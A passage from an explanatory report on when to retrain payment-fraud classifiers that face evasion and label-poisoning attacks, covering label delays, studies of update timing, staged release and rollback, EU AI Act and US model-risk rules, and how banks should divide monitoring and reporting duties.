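Unless the attack grows, waiting is unlikely to let through many more frauds than that. The calculation assumes that the fraudsters keep using the same disguise at the same rate, that a new model goes live immediately, and that a model trained at day 30 would restore recall to 75%. If false labels in its training data caused the day-30 model to stop only half of the extra frauds, waiting would let through 1,125 more frauds than retraining at day 30.

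The balance also depends on how quickly customers report fraud. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model at the payment company Ant International and includes a real reporting curve. The curve covers payments from April and May 2026 and the fraud reports that had arrived by late October. Of those reports, 65.5% came within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 and 98.3% within 120. Frauds still unreported by then are excluded, so the true curve is somewhat slower. The table applies this curve to the same 1,250 missed frauds. It also includes the disguise from an earlier section whose victims report nothing in the first month.

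| | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, invented issuer's curve | 750 | 375 | 63 |
| False labels, Ant International's curve | 431 | 179 | 21 |
| False labels, disguise that victims notice late | 1,050 | 825 | 325 |
| Extra frauds missed since day 30 | 0 | 750 | 2,250 |

With Ant International's curve, waiting until day 120 instead of day 60 removes only 158 more false labels and lets 1,500 more frauds through. With the late-reported disguise, 325 false labels remain even after 120 days.

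The issuer can also retrain twice, at day 30 and again at day 120, when most of the labels are right. Apart from the cost of the extra retraining, the early model does harm only if it is worse than the one it replaces.

Whether retraining makes the model worse depends on how the current model scores the disguised payments. In the earlier example, 500 disguised frauds were mixed with 10,000 similar genuine payments, so the true risk was 4.8%. If the current model estimates the risk at 0.5%, retraining improves it once customers have reported about a tenth of the frauds, but if the estimate is already 3%, retraining makes the model worse until they have reported 63%. The invented issuer would reach 63% around day 53. Ant International's customers would have passed it by day 30, and the victims who notice late would not have reached it by day 120.

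Early retraining is most useful when the current model scores the disguised payments as almost completely safe. Waiting is more useful when the model already scores them as somewhat suspicious and training on the new labels would lower those scores.

### What studies of update timing found

Researchers have worked on this problem in card fraud since at least 2015. Solozobov writes that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argued that year that, while fraud is changing, an operator has to carefully manage both investigators' quick feedback and the labels that arrive later.

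The most relevant test of fast updating is in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*. It used about 6.5 million bank accounts that customers had newly added as transfer recipients. The models predicted whether criminals would use each account for fraud within 30 days. Most fraudulent accounts came to light within a few days, and accounts not identified as fraudulent within 30 days counted as genuine. Some models learned from each case as soon as its label arrived, while others retrained only after a full month of labels.

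The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve over eight months. A perfect ranking would score 100%, and a random one about 0.1%.

| Update method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn from each label at once (best model) | 14.2% |
| Retrain monthly on the latest month | 19.2% |
| Train once on three months, never update | 19.9% |
| Retrain monthly on the latest three months | 23.4% |

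The first row doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that learned immediately also used a different algorithm. The other three rows all use XGBoost, so they are a fairer comparison. A month of data contained only around 540 frauds, and a model trained only on that data did slightly worse than one that never updated. An operator that wants its model to learn a new disguise quickly should therefore add the recent frauds to its older data rather than replace that data.

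Even after a quick decision to retrain, a new model can take weeks to enter service. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, describes the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where labels take about 10 days and the checks before release take another 28. The bank's security policy also forbids feeding live data to a model without manual checks. At the invented issuer, 28 more days of the evasion attack would mean 700 more missed frauds.

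Simonetto and colleagues compared ways of scheduling updates on 1.1 million of the bank's transactions, which a model had to accept or refuse. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The best score was 0.591 when they ignored the delays and 0.587 when they included them, a difference that they estimate corresponds to more than 1,000 transactions. Including the delays also changed which method was best, so a bank that tests its update policy without them may pick the wrong one.

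On a data set of electricity prices, with the same total delay of 38 days, no retraining schedule did better than never retraining, because each new model was out of date by the time it was ready. A gang that changed its evasion tactics every few weeks could put a bank in the same position.

#### A schedule or an alarm?

An operator can retrain at regular intervals or whenever a monitor raises an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule gave 70% accuracy after a sudden change, compared with 61% to 62% for two kinds of alarm. One alarm, triggered by a high error rate, used most of its retrainings on random noise before the change.

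The problem was worse on fraud data. Dasari tested a drift alarm on IEEE-CIS, the online payment data that Solozobov also used. In 51 of 54 trial settings, false alarms used up the alarm's whole allowance. Errors on rare frauds fluctuate so much that they triggered the alarm without any drift.

Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately and expects late labels to hurt alarm-based policies further. The evidence from BGL BNP Paribas is more favourable to alarms. With realistic label delays, retraining 32 times on one detector's alarms worked better than the best regular schedule did with 136 retrainings, although schedules worked best when the bank was limited to seven retrainings or fewer. A regular schedule also prevents attackers from provoking a retraining by faking drift.

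Some researchers base the decision on a forecast. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) predicts future performance and weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) trains a policy to choose between updating the model and deferring. On flight-delay data, the policy updated the model in under 2% of decision periods, compared with 10% for a fixed schedule, and had a higher F1 score. But its balanced accuracy was about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the underlying model had learned very little that an update could improve. A fraud team using either approach would also have to include the cost of learning from false labels, which is hard to forecast.

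### Using recent data before the labels settle

The simplest compromise is to keep new records out of training until their labels are reliable. *SEED* (2026), a malware detector, holds them back for one, three or eleven months because antivirus verdicts on a new file can keep changing for that long. The right delay depends heavily on the field. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) treats a company's "not fraud" label as reliable only after eight years.

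An operator can shorten the delay for fraud only, by training on confirmed frauds at once and holding back payments it merely assumes are legitimate. The model then gets examples of a new disguise sooner, but what it learns can be distorted. Suppose a shop opens in March and receives 4,000 payments, of which 40 turn out to be fraud. If the operator adds only those 40, every training example from that shop is a fraud. The model may then treat all payments there as fraudulent, although the true risk is 1%. Adding payments that investigators have audited and found genuine would reduce the problem.

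In the bank-transfer study, the models that learned immediately also received labels for fraudulent transfers weeks before labels for genuine ones. This may have contributed to their poor results, though the study didn't test it.

#### Weighting labels by their age

Another option is to use all the recent data but correct for the missing reports. If customers report a share r(t) of missed frauds within t days, each reported fraud from t days ago counts as 1/r(t) frauds. Frauds that investigators caught need no correction, because their labels are complete.

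In the example of the 500 disguised frauds, customers have reported 200 after 30 days, so a new model trained without weighting learns a risk of 1.9%. If the operator gives each report a weight of 2.5, the 200 reports count as 500 frauds. The operator then reduces the combined weight of the 10,300 payments without a report to 10,000, and the model learns the true risk of 4.8% three months before the labels are nearly complete.

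The correction depends on an accurate reporting curve. Disguised fraud that customers report later than usual, or a change in their reporting habits, distorts both the correction and the estimate of recall. The weighting also multiplies dishonest disputes along with honest ones, which gives an attacker who files false reports more influence over the model.

#### Temporary rules

An issuer can add a rule sooner than it can deploy a new model. If early reports show that the disguised frauds share a merchant type and a range of amounts, the issuer can require extra verification for such payments the same day, then remove the rule once a new model catches these frauds. Verification is usually better than blocking because it lets honest customers pay and can still produce a label. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists more manual review and a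 more conservative policy among the responses to an alert that stop short of a full return to an earlier model.

An operator can also train on artificial frauds without waiting for customers' reports, but in the Italian bank experiment this caused many more false alarms.

### Releasing a new model and returning to an old one

Many payment companies first run a new model alongside the current one. The new model scores live payments but does not affect decisions. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large processors.

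Parallel running is safe, but late labels bias the comparison towards the current model. Suppose that in one month the new model would have caught 150 frauds that the current model missed, and would have missed 100 that the current model caught. The new model is better by 50 frauds. But after 30 days, investigators have confirmed all 100 of the current model's catches, while customers have reported only 60 of the 150 frauds it missed, so the new model appears worse by 40. Investigators can correct this by checking payments that only the new model flags.

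A staged release, in which the new model makes real decisions for a small share of customers, avoids this bias because investigators check both models' alerts. Suppose the issuer assigns a random 20% of cards to the new model and lets both models flag the same share of payments. Those cards would have about 93 frauds in a week. A model with the usual recall of 75% would catch about 70, and one that the disguise still worked against would catch about 35. The issuer could see the difference within days of the week's end. However, a model with a backdoor would also pass this test if the attacker had not yet started using the pattern.

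#### Evidence on staged release and rollback

Staged release takes time, and the best evidence on whether it is worth the delay is mixed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains only when it has detected drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has clearly fallen. The new model handles 20% of cases at first and then all of them. If it does clearly worse than the old model, the system restores the old one (a rollback).

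The system was compared with simpler policies on 13 data streams, none of them payments. When retraining required few resources, policies that released every new model immediately had the best average results. Removing the staged release improved the system's results on 11 of the 13 streams. The two stages took up 3,700 of the roughly 6,390 cases in each update cycle, because the system had to test the new model on enough cases and then wait for their labels. This delayed the release of good models. When retraining required many resources, the full system beat the simplest policies on four streams.

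The test closest to poisoning used flight records that the researchers had corrupted in a way meant to escape the system's data checks, which flagged only 0.5% of the corruption. The system restored an earlier model in 22 of 30 runs, but of about 539,000 predictions, it still got about 25,800 fewer right than a policy that retrained after each drift alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this partly to the system's training on fewer examples.

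These results are a reason not to assume that a rollback always helps, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on fraud models. Nobody designed the corruption to make the next model approve particular cases. The corruption was also permanent, so a model trained on corrupted records was at least learning what later records would look like. And the study counted every wrong prediction equally, whereas a poisoned fraud model can cause large losses through a few hundred errors that barely affect its accuracy.

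A rollback also requires an old model that is clean. The issuer could train a fallback model every month using only payments at least 120 days old. In normal times, each month of its data would contain about 25 false "legitimate" labels, compared with 300 in data that is 30 days old. Waiting doesn't protect the fallback model from frauds that nobody reports or from crafted purchases with true labels, which is another reason to keep some much older versions.

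The bank-transfer study gives a rough idea of how much worse a model performs if it isn't retrained. By August 2022, the model trained on data from the previous autumn scored 22.6%, while the one retrained each month on three months of data scored 28.9%. A gap of this size may be acceptable for a few weeks while the operator investigates.

After a rollback, the operator has to decide when to resume training on new data. When Sadeghian and colleagues' system finds corrupted data, it blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit passes. That would be a poor test for poisoned payments, which are meant to look normal. An operator needs a better reason to trust the new data, such as tracing the false labels and showing that retraining without them restores recall.

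### When retraining cannot help

These options work only if a model could recognise the disguised frauds given the right labels. Sometimes its features don't contain enough information to tell fraud from genuine purchases. Suppose 100,000 purchases have nearly identical features, and 750 of them are fraud. Even a perfect model trained on perfect labels would give each one a risk of about 0.75%. If investigators spent all of their 3,000 monthly checks on these purchases, they would find about 22 of the 750 frauds.

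The 2,250 extra frauds in the earlier calculation would get through whether the issuer retrained sooner or waited for better labels. An operator can check for this problem by training a model on months whose labels are nearly complete and testing it on other frauds of the same kind. If the model still misses most of them, late labels are probably not the cause.

A new feature may separate the frauds from the genuine purchases. Suppose 80% of the 750 frauds come from a device that the customer has never used before, compared with 2% of the genuine purchases. The issuer can then pick out the 2,585 purchases made on new devices, of which 600 (23%) are fraud. Investigators could check them all within a month, although they would have to set aside most of their other alerts.

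Without such a feature, the issuer can add a check to all 100,000 purchases, such as asking customers to confirm the payment in the bank's app. At 180 dollars per fraud, the expected loss is 1.35 dollars per purchase, so even a check that stopped every fraud would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that per purchase, including the sales lost when honest customers gave up.

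## What must be monitored and reported, and by whom?

The main EU and US rules on models let the bank decide when to retrain a fraud classifier under attack. They deal more with what the bank monitors, documents and, in a few cases, reports to an authority. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, mostly don't apply to fraud detection.

### Which fraud systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 5(b) of Annex III, these include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, explains that the point makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. An ordinary card-fraud classifier would probably fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it assesses payments, not whether a customer will repay a loan.

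The exception matters more for systems that both assess creditworthiness and detect fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, limit the exception to systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. Checks for money laundering and terrorist financing don't qualify, though they usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness. Insurers have no equivalent exception. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

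A fraud system can also be high-risk because it infers people's emotions or intentions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a call-centre system that infers customers' emotions from their voices among the high-risk uses, and the same category covers inferring intentions. A bank that analyses callers' voices for signs of deception could therefore be using a high-risk system. In critical infrastructure, by contrast, AI used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as high-risk under the guidelines.

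Most banks can therefore run a card-fraud classifier without taking on the Act's high-risk duties. But an attack on the exempt classifier can affect a model that isn't exempt. If a bank's credit model uses past fraud flags as an input, every missed fraud makes the person behind it look like a safer borrower.

### What high-risk systems have to do

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI. It lists data poisoning and model evasion separately but does not set different duties for them, prescribe a test or specify an acceptable loss.

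Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. On a broad reading, this includes missed fraud that becomes a "legitimate" training example, whether or not anyone meant to poison the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, likewise separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted outputs. An operator often can't tell which kind of cause is responsible until it investigates, so it needs the same records for both paragraphs.

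The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, as Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring* describes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* points out that the Act doesn't specify how to do this when labels are missing.

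Under *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

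The European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident in that guidance. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* narrows the duty for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. They report only breaches of fundamental rights, so they would not have to report a large theft under the Act even if it counted as serious harm to property. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* applies this limit to financial services, where firms already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

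So even if a bank's system is high-risk, an attack that lets thieves steal millions would probably not require a report under the AI Act, though one that led the system to turn away customers of one ethnic group might. Whether DORA requires a report depends on the incident. Someone who breaks into the training database has clearly compromised the bank's systems, but a disguised payment passes through them normally.

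The 15-day limit also starts when the company learns of the incident, which could be months after the harm began if labels arrive late. A company that monitors poorly will learn of it even later, so the deadline gives companies little incentive to detect incidents early.

#### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. Article 15 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

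The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists both as applicable from that day for certain regulated products. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet, so it is unclear what, if anything, a bank would have to report before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which suggests that lawmakers expected monitoring to begin in December 2027.

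Systems already in use on the new date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The amended article does not mention retraining. A bank that retrains a credit model every night on new data, with the same features and algorithm, could reasonably argue that the design hasn't changed. If that argument holds, the model could learn from poisoned data for years without coming under Article 15.

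Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but they are late, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for the postponement. Until they arrive, the guidance on AI data security that agencies from the United States and allied countries issued in May 2025 is a useful starting point. It isn't binding, and it treats poisoned data and drift as separate risks. Evasion doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the fraudster doesn't alter the training data and the resulting change looks like ordinary drift.

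### What US regulators ask for

Solozobov cites SR 11-7, the 2011 US model-risk guidance, as a source of monitoring duties. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that agency's version of the old guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) announces the same change for the banks it supervises.

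The new guidance recommends "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. How a bank does this, and how often it produces monitoring reports, depend partly on what data are available. Solozobov complains that regulatory frameworks assume access to outcomes that don't exist yet. The new guidance avoids that assumption, but it has no specific rule for late outcomes and offers no substitute for them. A bank could follow the guidance whether it waited four months for its labels or estimated recall from customers' early reports.

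The agencies also cannot enforce the guidance as a set of rules. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional fraud classifiers, but not generative AI, AI agents or simple if-then rules. It therefore does not cover a temporary rule that a bank adds to stop a new evasion tactic, even if that rule affects more customers than the model does.

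The guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. A bank could therefore use an urgently retrained model against evasion. The guidance also warns that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data. For example, a fraud model, its fallback and the model that predicts its errors could all have learned from the same false labels.

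### Why one owner rarely suffices

Suppose the invented issuer's recall falls from 75% to 50%, as in the mixed case of the replay test, where both the payments and the model had changed. The head of fraud operations sees fewer alerts and more customers reporting frauds that the model missed. Fraudsters seem to have found a new way to evade the model, and retraining quickly seems to be the remedy. The developers can see that the new model scores some payments lower than the old one did, but that could simply mean it has learned something. To find out what happened, they need the disputes, the history of every label and both models, which are usually held by different departments.

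The departments also have different incentives. Fraud operations is responsible for this month's losses, so it will usually want a new model sooner. The developers may be reluctant to conclude that their own pipeline let in bad data. The US guidance mentions this kind of conflict between the groups that develop and validate models, and recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, independent experts with enough standing to change the outcome.

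Some of the evidence may be held outside the bank. A bank that buys labels from a vendor or a shared fraud database may receive only the word "fraud" or "legitimate", without learning who assigned the label or when. The US guidance notes that vendors may not hand over their underlying data. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank that buys fraud labels would benefit from a similar contract, which could require the source and date of each label and prompt notice of any correction.

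The following division of work is a suggestion, since no regulator prescribes one.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Records to keep | Features and scores as first calculated, alerts, investigators' findings, disputes sorted by transaction date | The source and full history of each label, each model's training data, code and settings, old models |
| Earliest usable signal | Fewer alerts, within days; more early reports from customers, after about five weeks | Label changes with no matching report, the same day; unexpected score changes in the new model, before its release |
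| Owner | Fraud operations, with the disputes team | Data engineering, with the developers and label suppliers |
| Who may stop retraining | Nobody, on evidence of evasion alone | Data engineering, for up to a week; only the model risk officer can extend it |
| What triggers an internal report | Estimated recall below an agreed limit, or an unexplained fall in alerts | A loss that follows the new model in the replay test, or label changes that nobody can explain |

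Any pause in retraining has a time limit because it can be expensive. In the earlier example of an evasion attack, two more weeks without a model that stops the extra frauds would cost the issuer about $63,000. Data engineers should be able to pause retraining within an hour of suspecting a problem, but someone who also sees the losses should decide whether to continue the pause.

The operator can issue an internal report before it knows the cause. If alerts fall by a quarter, the committee should hear about it that week, even if it is still unclear whether fraud has fallen or become better disguised. The operator needs to decide separately whether it has to notify an authority. A fraud team may not know the legal tests, so it makes sense to send every internal report to the compliance team, which can check it against DORA, the AI Act and any national rules.

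### What an honest monitoring report contains

Solozobov argues in a companion paper that the limits of label-free monitoring are "boundaries to be documented", and proposes alerts that state which monitors were triggered, how serious the problem seems and what to do next. Such an alert is more useful than a PSI value alone, but it leaves out what the monitors could not have detected. Solozobov would also base each alert on the evidence-sufficiency score, which falls as labels age even if the model is working normally.

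The US guidance gives a reason to go further: people who use a model's output benefit from knowing its limitations. For payments that are now 30 days old, the invented issuer's report in a normal month could include these points:

- **Recall.** The records show 88%. After correction for frauds that customers haven't reported yet, the estimate is 75%. This assumes that they have reported 40% of the missed frauds so far. If they have reported only 30%, recall is 69%, and if they have reported 50%, it is 79%.
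- **Age of the reporting curve.** The 40% comes from payments made at least four months ago. It may be wrong for a new kind of fraud.
- **Input monitors.** None raised an alarm. They would probably have stayed silent even if fraudsters had disguised 750 more frauds.
- **Training data.** About 300 frauds from the month are still labelled legitimate. The current model has learned from them.
- **Not covered.** Fraud that victims never notice, and crafted purchases whose labels are correct.

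The range in the first point matters more than the 75% estimate, which the committee shouldn't treat as a measured result. If the committee has decided to act whenever recall falls below 70%, it can't rule out from the report that this has already happened. It can then wait for more reports, pay for better evidence or act at once.

The same applies to reassuring results. Suppose the issuer investigates 500 randomly chosen approved payments and finds no fraud. The chance of finding none is about 78% in a normal month and still about 53% when fraudsters have disguised half of the frauds the model used to catch. The result hardly helps to tell the two situations apart, so a report should give the chance that a check would have found a problem of a stated size.

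Other monitors need similar notes. The companion paper lists a blind spot for each kind it considers. For example, comparing several models fails if all of them get worse in the same way, and a count of manual reviews can miss gradual change that stays within the normal range. It would be better for each report to list only the blind spots that affect that month's conclusions than to repeat the full list, because readers will soon stop noticing text that never changes.

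A report like this would help a fraudster, so the operator should limit who receives the full version. The committee still needs the figures, but not details such as which features the hidden second model uses.

Article 15 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics", but doesn't specify which metrics. A vendor could choose overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of fraud detection when fraud is rare. A bank buying a model should ask for its recall on frauds from a recent period for which reporting is complete, and for the date of the newest fraud in the test data.

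### Do separate controls duplicate work?

The best argument against separate controls is that one disguised payment can be both evasion and, once it enters the training data, poisoning. Fraud operations may open a case for the evasion and data engineering another for the poisoning, perhaps without knowing about each other. Each team may also assume that the other is dealing with the payment.

Regulators also want to avoid duplication. The AI Act narrows the reporting duty for financial firms to avoid two reports on the same incident, and the Omnibus calls for supervision without overlaps or inconsistent interpretations. The US guidance adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how a bank organises its risk department. A small team could well do better than two departments if its review is more thorough.

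This is a strong case for sharing records, but a weaker one for having a single person decide. In the mixed case, a single owner from fraud operations would probably retrain on the newest data and might keep the poisoned data. An owner from data engineering might only return to the old model, which would do nothing about the new evasion method.

A reasonable compromise is to open one case file for each suspected attack and have one team investigate whether the payments have changed and another whether the model has changed. Both teams work from the same transaction numbers and label history, and the model risk officer decides whether to retrain. This adds one investigation but doesn't require a second monitoring system. At a firm too small for two teams, one person can do both investigations, with an outside reviewer checking any decision to retrain on disputed data.

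### How much protection does each firm need?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2025) that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that attackers can't easily subvert. Robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The paper cites an earlier survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building them.

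Raff and colleagues support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong about attacks no more often than about anything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust model is worthwhile only if

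z < A × p

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

For the invented issuer, with 750 disguised frauds in a million payments, the limit is only about 0.075 points, so the robust model can make about 750 extra errors to prevent 750 frauds. But not all errors cost the same. If a missed fraud costs 180 dollars and a false alarm costs 6 dollars of an investigator's time, the issuer could accept about 22,000 extra false alarms a month and still break even.

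The issuer's investigators can check only 3,000 alerts a month, so they would run out of time long before the issuer ran out of money. The calculation leaves out this limit and the honest customers whose payments the bank delays. Still, the example shows that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, which fits the paper's broader point that the need for robustness varies between firms.

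Fraud detection is also one of the cases that concern Raff and colleagues more, because a fraud model faces customers who may be attackers. They consider a purely internal model a less likely target. They also accept that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary error, for instance if a thief moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. The figure they cite for training, 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computing, may not apply to the decision-tree models common in fraud detection.

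The paper's distinction between security and robustness is more useful here than the calculation. The paper defines security as the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying a model. Most of the records in the table above belong to security, and a firm can keep them without making its model less accurate. So the paper is a reason to start by keeping label histories and old models before adopting a robust classifier, but it doesn't justify monitoring less.

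Cryptographic signatures, which Raff and colleagues recommend, are one of the cheaper protections against poisoning. They show whether anyone has altered a record since a trusted party signed it, so they would reveal if an intruder changed labels in the database. But they wouldn't help with a missed fraud, because the bank itself would sign the false "legitimate" label, or with a crafted purchase, because its label is true.

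A large issuer that trains its own model every night probably needs everything in the table. A small online shop that uses its payment processor's fraud scores has no training data to protect and no model to roll back. Its main job is to record disputes accurately and pass them on promptly, because the processor may train its next model on them. It should also ask who checks the dispute labels and how soon the processor would tell customers about a poisoned model.
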